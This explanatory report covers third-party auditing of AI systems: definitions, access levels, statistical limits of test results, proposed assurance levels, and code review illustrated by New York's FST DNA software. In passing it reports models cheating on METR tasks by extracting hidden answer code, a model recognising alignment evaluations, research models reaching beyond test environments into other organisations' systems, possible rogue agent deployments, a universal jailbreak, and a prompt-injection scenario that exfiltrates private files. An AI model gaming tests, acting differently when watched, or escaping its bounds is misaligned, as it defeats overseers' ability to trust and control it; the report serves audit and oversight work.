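# Third-party auditing of AI systems: code review, algorithmic assessment and continuous inspection

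## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outsider examines the system, or the organisation that builds it, checks stated claims or standards against evidence, and reports a conclusion. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out.

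Accountants, software engineers, social scientists and safety researchers do not all mean the same thing by "audit", so this section begins with definitions.

### Audit and its neighbours

Suppose a company sells a model that scores job applications and tells its customers that the model treats men and women alike. Several people might investigate that claim.

A researcher sends the model a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name, and publishes the average difference in score. This is an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations operating them. The researcher need not say whether the difference is acceptable.

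Verification establishes whether a specific claim is true. If the company claims in its brochure that the model shortlisted 31% of the men and 30% of the women last year, someone with the logs can recount. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain for testing and certification in every industry, applies verification to events that have already occurred and results already obtained. An employer choosing a model usually cares most about its future use, but a claim about that ("it will treat men and women alike in your graduate recruitment") calls for validation instead, and the evidence can only show that the claim is plausible.

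Assessment is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer, whether rigorous or informal, and with or without inside information. By this definition, a journalist who tests the model on a dozen made-up applicants has assessed it.

An audit requires more than that. ISO/IEC describes it as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. The auditor needs those requirements before starting, because they determine which information is relevant. For the hiring model, the auditor would first define "alike", then gather evidence, which might include both the researcher's measurement and the recount, and report a conclusion.

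In the same vocabulary, inspection means examining an object and judging whether it meets detailed requirements or, on the basis of professional experience, general ones. An inspector might visit one employer to check whether the installed model is the version the auditor tested and who can change the cut-off score. Continuous inspection extends this work over time through monitoring, repeated checks and a new review whenever the system changes.

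Certification is a formal statement that a system or management process met a standard when it was assessed. It is one possible result of an audit. The auditor can instead find that the company's claim is false.

### First, second and third parties

An examination of the hiring model is first-party if the company's own staff carry it out, or if a consultant does so on the company's behalf and under its control, which is an example ISO/IEC gives. If an employer tests the model before buying it, the examination is second-party, because the employer has an interest in the model as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object being examined.

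An external audit is still first-party, not third-party, if the developer directs the outside firm and can overrule its scope and methods. Payment by the developer does not by itself determine whether an audit is third-party. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another body's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor that is free of a client's control may still be less impartial because it hopes the client will hire it again.

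The standards do not fully agree on how to classify government regulators. ISO/IEC counts regulators that implement consumer-protection law as second parties because it sees them as representing users. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. For most purposes, whom the auditor answers to matters more than the label.

### The parts of an audit

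Every audit has an object, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a reader. If the report omits any of these, it is hard to tell what the audit established.

The object of an audit is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC allows it to be a product, process, design, body of data, claim, person or organisation, or a combination of these. For example, the hiring model, the company's procedure for updating it and the claim in the brochure are three different objects.

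The criteria are the claims, rules or standards against which the auditor judges the evidence. ISO's examples include published standards, an organisation's own policies and legal requirements. The choice of criteria can decide the result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. A model that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors for either sex, but it shortlists 40% of the men and 60% of the women. It would pass an audit that required equal error rates and fail one that required equal shortlisting rates. Companies can also make claims too weak to be worth checking. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that says only that it thought about safety before deploying a system. They conclude that auditors should judge developers against relevant standards as well as their own statements.

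Evidence can be test results, logs, documents, interviews or direct observation. In ISO's order of work, the auditor collects and verifies information, generates findings from it, determines the conclusions and then prepares the report. Verification is a separate step because much of the information comes from the auditee, the organisation under audit.

An auditor's conclusion states how far the audited object meets the criteria, which may be only partly. The conclusion's assurance level is how much confidence it deserves, which depends on how much access and time the auditor had and how much checking they did.

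It is easy to overlook that an audit report's readers have different needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators should receive the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. But a report that tells a board what to fix may be of little use to an employer deciding whether to rely on the model for its own vacancies and applicants.

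### What there is to audit in an AI system

An AI system includes more than a model. Its source code prepares the data, trains the model and runs it. The training data in this case might be ten years of applications and recruiters' decisions on them. Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how the model converts an input into an output. The configuration consists of the instructions, filters, tools and settings that shape the model's behaviour in use. The system also includes people, such as the engineers who change it and the recruiters who act on its scores.

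Unequal treatment can enter through any of these. Even if the code has no errors, the training data may reflect a decade of recruiters preferring men. The weights may produce the same scores for men and women, but one employer may switch on a filter that removes everyone with a two-year gap in employment, which will exclude more women than men wherever mothers take most of the parental leave. Recruiters may also overrule the software mainly when it ranks a woman first, even if it works as intended.

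A claim that an AI system was audited is incomplete unless it names the part that was examined, and preferably the version and settings. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake behind such incomplete claims an abstraction error, which means examining one component in isolation and treating the result as enough to judge the whole system or organisation. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, so even a rigorous test of a model cannot settle every safety claim.

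### Kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on what the auditee lets the auditor reach. The usual terms come from software and security testing.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | A use in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for inputs of the auditor's choosing | Send paired applications and compare the scores |
| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or the model's intermediate reasoning | See whether the reasoning refers to the applicant's sex |
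| White-box | The full internals, including the weights, with the ability to train the model further | Look for an internal signal that tracks the applicant's sex and test whether it moves the score |
| Documents and data | Source code, training data, logs, internal test results, minutes | Find out what the company's own tests showed before the sale |
| Staff | Interviews, walkthroughs, attendance at meetings | Ask who approved the filter, and why |

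An auditor can have the access in the last two rows without the access in the first three, or the reverse. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. Someone with a complete copy of the weights may still not know what data produced them. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to board minutes, approval emails, signed statements by management and informal conversations with employees.

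Definitions of white-box access differ. Brundage and colleagues include training data, while Casper and colleagues exclude both training data and source code. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. Readers of an audit report that claims only "white-box access" therefore can't tell whether the auditor had the training data, so the report should list what the auditor received.

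Black-box access is the weakest form of access to a trained model, and Brundage and colleagues describe it as typical of current third-party evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. The method suits AI because auditors can easily repeat queries to a model, such as submitting the same thousand job applications twice, which they could not do with a human hiring manager.

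### Where algorithm auditing comes from

AI auditing comes partly from financial auditing. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer", according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new US law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required more attention to financial reporting and fraud. In software engineering, the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the applicable regulations, standards, plans and procedures.

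Third-party AI auditing also grew out of the study of discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development designed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compared the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms in the same way. It opens with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines had tuned to show its own flights first, until US regulators in 1984 required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request.

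Sandvig and colleagues described five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and study it.
- A noninvasive user audit draws on what ordinary users report or share about their normal use of a platform.
- A scraping audit sends the platform repeated automatic queries.
- A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users.
- A crowdsourced audit gives the same job to hired people or volunteers.

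They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because US computer-crime law made scraping and sock puppets legally risky. They also noticed that auditing a search engine differs from the housing studies, which had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, so that no single landlord mattered much. A search engine audit targets a named company, which can be expected to resist.

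By 2021 this had become a small field. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits, 25 of them on search, and found code auditing underexplored. It defined an audit as any empirical study that investigated a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. Such a study need not test the system against requirements fixed in advance, so it may not qualify as an audit in ISO/IEC's sense.

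Raji and colleagues had meanwhile turned to internal auditing, arguing that external auditors could see only a model's outputs and usually arrived after release, when the system had already affected people. Their framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors review the intended use and its likely social impact, map the people and components involved, collect the documentation (or have the engineers write what is missing), and test the risks prioritized in the earlier stages. All of this can happen before launch, early enough for the company to abandon the product. Because the auditors are employees, this is a first-party audit, although Raji and colleagues expected its documentation to help outside auditors later. The frontier AI auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose would give independent outsiders the kind of access that Raji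 and colleagues could assume only for employees.

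## What an audit conclusion can and cannot establish

Even an auditor with an employee's access can conclude only what the evidence supports, and some conclusions need far more evidence than others. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

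An auditor of the hiring model might report that it scored two otherwise identical applications differently because of the first name, that the company tested every update for bias as its policy requires, that the model wrongly rejects between 2% and 4% of qualified applicants, or that the model is safe to use. Of these, the scoring fault is the easiest to prove and the model's safety is the hardest.

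### Four kinds of conclusion

One reproducible example proves that a fault exists. If the model repeatedly scores Emily's application above Lakisha's and the two are otherwise identical, the claim that it ignores names is false, even if it treats a thousand other pairs alike. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a similar finding about the company's GPT-5.5 model. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a single pattern of attack that got past the safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They did not need a representative sample of attacks to show that the safeguards could be bypassed.

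An auditor who finds a fault still has to check that it lies in the system and not in the test, and to record the settings used. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capability. A failure in such an evaluation may not occur in the public product. The auditor also cannot tell from one example how often the fault occurs.

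To establish that a company followed a rule, the auditor needs a precise rule, a complete list of the occasions when it applied, and a trustworthy record of each. Suppose the company must run a bias test before every update and released 12 updates last year. Twelve test reports, each dated before the matching release, support the conclusion, and one missing report refutes it. The complete list is the hardest to obtain, because if a thirteenth update was never logged, nothing in the records would show that a test report was missing. A company can also follow its rule perfectly while using a bias test that would miss most bias.

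A measured rate requires a definition of failure, enough cases and a sample that resembles real use. The auditor then reports a range, because another sample would have given a slightly different figure. But the range usually covers only this sampling error, and other choices can matter more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

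| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If it had published only the top row, readers would have seen a range that excludes both of the other estimates. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

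Another weakness of capability measurements is that a model may do better with more resources. When the AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) in a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound, but an upper bound would be much more useful to someone worried about a dangerous capability.

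A claim that a system is safe covers every use, including uses nobody has thought of and attempts to make the system fail. It also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle. Developers therefore make a "safety case", a structured argument that combines test results, safeguards and assumptions. An auditor can check whether each step of the argument holds.

In 2026 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model, and METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's finding does not show that the risk was high, since a claim can be true even when the argument for it is poor.

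Traditional pre-deployment evaluations cannot validate some parts of a safety case. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wanted to know whether further training would remove bad behaviour or only teach models to hide it from the company's monitoring. METR said this was impossible to validate in such an evaluation because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

### When the auditor finds no failures

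Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent tests and the system passes them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the system would pass any one test with probability 0.99 and all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A perfect result would be even less likely at any higher failure rate. So the auditor can report a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

The real failure rate may be zero, but 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day if people use the system a million times a day.

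The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as an auditor runs more tests. With no failures in *n* tests, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so bringing it down to one failure a day takes about three million clean tests. A single failure also changes the bound less than one might expect. In 300 tests, it would raise the bound only from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote ten prompts and reworded each 30 times, and the rewording made no difference to the model, the auditor effectively ran only ten tests. Zero failures in ten tests gives an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate.

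The 1% bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If all 300 tests are in English but 5% of users write in Portuguese, the bound applies only to the English requests. The 50,000 Portuguese requests made each day could all fail without the audit detecting it. Running another 10,000 tests in English would tighten the bound without revealing anything about Portuguese.

Attackers deliberately look for rare failures, so a failure that ordinary users would trigger once in ten million requests may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to cause it. For this reason, OpenAI recommends testing safeguards against the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, instead of estimating an average failure rate over typical prompts.

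A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive system with this ability could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently once deployed. In its tests of GPT-5.5, the model had reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of recognising an alignment evaluation in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore better evidence of how the model behaves in the test than of how it behaves in ordinary use.

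Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance, and that governments should require evaluation to continue while systems are in use. Continued evaluation would give auditors cases from actual use, but only after some failures had reached users.

### Levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Limited assurance comes from a lighter examination and is usually worded negatively, stating that the reviewer found nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence for the auditor to state positively that the accounts are fair. Neither is a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing between the public, who believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors,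 whose mandate is more modest.

Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) were proposed in January 2026 for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A level describes how much assurance an audit provides in its conclusions, not how well the company performed. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

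| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and output probabilities; some internal documents; key staff | Gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | AAL-3 access, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections |
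| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
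| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply chain | Completely novel evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
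| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of what the company says about itself, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this an audit. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company has ample resources and takes every opportunity to cheat. It borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and could be used to check compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

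Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but they attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. The argument for paying more is that cheaper audits miss things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous.

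The readiness dates have a mixed record so far. The forecast for AAL-1 was safe, since Brundage and colleagues counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first examples. METR has since done more such reviews, including one for which Anthropic shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

Mid-2026 has passed, and by early December no published audit appeared to carry the AAL-2 label. Two projects have some of its features. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Like an AAL-2 audit, the assessment looked beyond a single product, but its window lasted only a month. The companies could also withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their information,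 and METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

The other project began in November 2026. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team's access includes unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, which is close to what AAL-2 requires. But Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

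The forecast was about when AAL-2 audits would become feasible, so the lack of a completed one does not refute it. However, Brundage and colleagues made the forecast conditional on investment in standard methods, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in September there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

AAL-3 looks further off than early 2027. An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything, but current agreements confine auditors to chosen topics. The technical tools are also still under development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. An AAL-3 engagement also lasts several years, so at best one could begin in early 2027.

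### Mistaking a part for the whole

A true finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe three ways these "abstraction errors" arise, apart from changes to a system's configuration after the audit.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer also has research models, early versions for partners, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which research models reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Outsiders could not discover or verify these events until the companies disclosed them. An audit of the public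 chatbots could have been entirely correct and still missed the danger.

An auditor can make the limits of a conclusion clear with one sentence about scope. METR stated in its review of Anthropic's report that the claims covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose one auditor finds that an assistant summarises web pages accurately, and another finds that an email tool sends only what the assistant instructs it to send. Together, the two may let a stranger plant an instruction on a web page that makes the assistant email out the user's private files. Conversely, a model with worrying capabilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Testing itself produced an example in 2026, when two of OpenAI's outside testing partners reported incidents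 in which models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries. OpenAI attributed these incidents to the test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing capabilities.

An auditor who attacks only a company's public service may find nothing wrong and greatly overstate the company's security, because the model's weights may be poorly protected. The service may check users' identities, limit their requests and filter harmful outputs, but anyone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

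### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues infer from these errors that the company as a whole is the most important level of analysis. For example, if a company conceals a large training run, its hardware records may show unexplained computing time. Auditors can learn from interviews about governance who wrote a document and under what incentives, which helps them judge how far to trust it. Brundage made the same case in a conversation with a legal scholar (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

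Cost is an obvious objection. A million dollars is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, but it could burden a smaller developer. Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role without one. Fortune (2026) reported that Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to take on the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers could organise sustained checks by their own staff. Outside auditors could then spend some of their time testing those checks instead of repeating them all, but they would have to rely more on the company.

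Breadth is a more serious problem, because spreading a fixed budget over more systems can weaken the conclusion about each one. If the auditor divides 300 tests equally among ten systems, a clean result leaves an upper bound of about 10% on each system's failure rate, compared with 1% if all 300 tests go to one system.

Auditors can offset this by asking a narrower question, so that readers can see what a company-level finding covers. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They exclude wider effects on society, such as the gradual loss of skills. In a progress report, METR (2025) announced its plan to assess companies as entities. Its *Frontier Risk Report* had a much narrower scope than Brundage and colleagues' proposal, covering only whether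 AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The vagueness objection is the hardest to answer. If an auditor reports that a company manages its risks well, it is unclear what evidence would have led to the opposite verdict. For example, the White House commitments set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, according to Stan. For the first month, an auditor may have no such standards to audit against, and after that the standards will be the companies' own. Brundage and colleagues themselves call for research on a standard framework for combining findings about different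 parts of a company into one picture.

Until such a framework exists, auditors can divide a broad question into specific claims that evidence could refute. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz reports that it will test four claims: that training did not encourage this behavior, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim needs its own evidence because any one could be false even if the others are true.

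An audit may cover only some of a company's systems, so auditors have good reason to ask for a full inventory and to name the systems they left out. But an audit need not reach a verdict on the whole company. An employer choosing a hiring model needs to know how that version of the model treats applicants, which a favourable report on the developer's governance would not show.

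## Code review

Code review means reading and analysing a system's source code and settings to learn what it does. An employer worried about the hiring model's career-gap filter can send in test applications with gaps of different lengths and see which ones the filter removes. A programmer with the source code can find the filter, read that it removes anyone with a gap of 24 months or more, and see which setting turns it on. Code review can also uncover a rule that no tester thought to look for, and it can explain why an output occurred, which is hard to work out from outputs alone.

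Auditors rarely get to review source code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who reviewed the code behind recommendations on the social network X, cite a 2025 survey of 176 algorithm audits that found only one study had inspected source code directly. Much of the practical experience with code review comes from American criminal courts, where defendants have fought for years to see the code of programs that interpret DNA evidence against them.

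### How a reviewer works

A reviewer starts by recording which version of the code is under review. Software teams usually keep code in a repository that records every change, and each saved state has an identifier computed from its contents, so changing a single character produces a different identifier. If the reviewer includes the identifier in the report, anyone with access can check the findings against the same code. Otherwise, the company can answer any criticism by saying that the code has since changed. The reviewer also needs to record the settings, because companies often store them outside the repository.

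The reviewer next has to find the code that runs, because old programs accumulate parts that are no longer used. If the hiring company replaced its career-gap filter but left the old one in place, a reviewer who searches for "gap" may report a rule that no longer affects anyone. It is safer to start from the results users see and trace them back through the code.

The reviewer then traces a decision to its inputs. Suppose the system rejects an applicant who scored 61. One line of code compares the score with a cut-off of 65, which comes from a settings file that the employer controls. The score comes from the model, and the code that calls the model lists the fields it receives. If the first name is not among them, the model cannot use it directly, but it may still infer the applicant's sex from other information, such as membership of a women's football club.

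Auditors next compare the code with its documentation, which might be a manual, a published paper or testimony given under oath. A mismatch matters even if the code works well, because customers and regulators relied on the description.

Reading the code shows what a suspect part can do. To learn how often that part changes the results, the reviewer runs the program twice on the same inputs, once with the part switched on and once with it off. If the program uses random numbers, both runs need the same ones. Any difference in the results then comes from that part.

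The main practical obstacle is the size of the code. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* describes a dispute over TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program with 170,000 lines of code. Its inventor estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to review it. Defence lawyers disputed this estimate, which assumes that the reviewer reads every line with equal care. A reviewer who traces particular decisions doesn't need to do that. The terms of access can be a bigger problem. The defence teams first learned that they would see the code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. They later won a copy that they could run, which they needed to switch parts of the program on or off.

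Automated tools do some of the tedious work. Static analysis examines code without running it. It can list every place that uses the career-gap filter, trace the applicant's name through the program, and flag common mistakes, such as storing a number in a space too small for it. Other tools examine the program as it runs. A coverage tool records which lines a set of tests executed, so the reviewer can see which lines remain untested, and a fuzzer feeds in large numbers of strange inputs to look for crashes. These tools are good at finding faults that can be defined in advance for any program. A reviewer still has to judge whether 24 months is a fair cut-off and find out whether the company told anyone about it. The tools also raise false alarms, and static analysis can fail to follow a program that decides only at run time which component to use.

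### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The crime laboratory in New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. For each comparison with a suspect, the program calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the laboratory data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 supports Hp and a ratio below 1 supports Hd. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 locations in the DNA and multiplies the results. The laboratory described ratios of 1 to 10 as "limited" support for Hp, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong".

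A state commission approved FST based on the laboratory's own validation study, and casework began in 2011. Staff soon found a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew results, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The laboratory took FST offline, had parts of it rewritten, did a "performance check" and returned it to use by July. It did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission about the change. The laboratory used FST in roughly 1,350 cases over about five and a half years, and it refused defence requests for the source code, saying it was proprietary.

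The first outside review of FST, the DNA analysis software, came in the federal case against Kevin Johnson, who was charged with possessing two guns. FST had produced a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the source code was relevant, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. The defence hired Nathan Adams, a computer scientist, to read it. He found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which did not appear in the published descriptions of FST or in the laboratory's sworn testimony. A court order stopped him from discussing the details until October 2017, when Caproni lifted it at ProPublica's request and ProPublica published the code.

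The function adds up the population frequencies of the genetic variants that the laboratory detected at each location. If the total reaches 97% in any of four reference populations, the program leaves that location out of the calculation. A total above 100% should be impossible, but contamination and other errors sometimes produced one. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the laboratory dealt with these errors by discarding any location that came near the limit. The results did not show that any location had been discarded.

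Suppose 14 locations together give a ratio of 200, and the fifteenth gives 0.1 because the suspect's DNA fits badly there. The ratio for all 15 is 20, or moderate support for the prosecution. If the function drops the fifteenth location, the ratio becomes 200, or strong support. Dropping a location that counts against the suspect would instead lower the ratio.

The laboratory defended the change in a 2017 affidavit by one of its managers, Eugene Lien, who said it had not affected the program's methodology and so did not need to go to the commission. To test this, Matthews and colleagues ran the published code with the function on and then off, using the 439 two- and three-person mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function dropped data from 104 of them (23.7%). They then compared the mixtures with their actual contributors, and the result moved to a different verbal category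 in 36 of 1,245 comparisons (2.9%). Most of the results were so extreme that dropping a location could hardly have changed the category. Among the 206 comparisons with a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 in at least one version, 17.5% changed category.

For real contributors, 24 of those 36 changes weakened the evidence against the suspect and 12 strengthened it. To test the effect on innocent people, which is the greater concern, Matthews and colleagues compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, making 28,000 comparisons. Switching the function on turned four correct exclusions into false inclusions and five false inclusions into correct exclusions. They found no evidence that the laboratory had set out to harm defendants, but did find a willingness to put in "sloppy fixes".

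Switching off the function only approximates the earlier program, because the code from before the 2011 change has never been made public. The mixtures also came from a laboratory study, and crime-scene samples might trigger the function more or less often. Even so, the results contradict Lien's claim that the change was immaterial. A shift in 2.9% of comparisons is small for the program as a whole, but a defendant whose result fell near a boundary had no way of knowing that the program had left something out.

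### Should auditors read code or test outputs?

The New York laboratory replaced FST with a rival program, STRmix, whose developers had already responded to a law review article calling for defendants to have access to source code. In that response, *A “Source” of Error*, Taylor, Bright and Buckleton (2017) wrote that finding subtle errors just by reading a program would be "nearly impossible". They said that every known coding error in STRmix had been found by comparing the program's output with a known answer, usually one worked out by hand, and that the programmers went to the relevant section of code only afterwards. They considered it more important for reviewers to see the result of each step in a calculation than to see the source code, but they accepted that the code should be open to scrutiny under confidentiality agreements.

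The FST case partly supports them, because the first sign of trouble came from outputs. Torres, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, recounts that before any defence expert had seen the code, a colleague, Clinton Hughes, built a copy of FST from the laboratory's stated calculations. On the validation data, the copy's answers often matched FST's but sometimes differed. Hughes's team checked the copy repeatedly and could not tell which program was wrong. Adams's reading of the code confirmed their suspicion that FST did not calculate what the laboratory said it did.

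Output testing would also have missed the function if the testers had looked only at error rates. Matthews and colleagues' tables show 23 false inclusions in the 28,000 comparisons whether the function was on or off, even though some individual results switched between inclusion and exclusion. Detecting such changes requires comparing each result with one from a second version of the program or an independently calculated answer.

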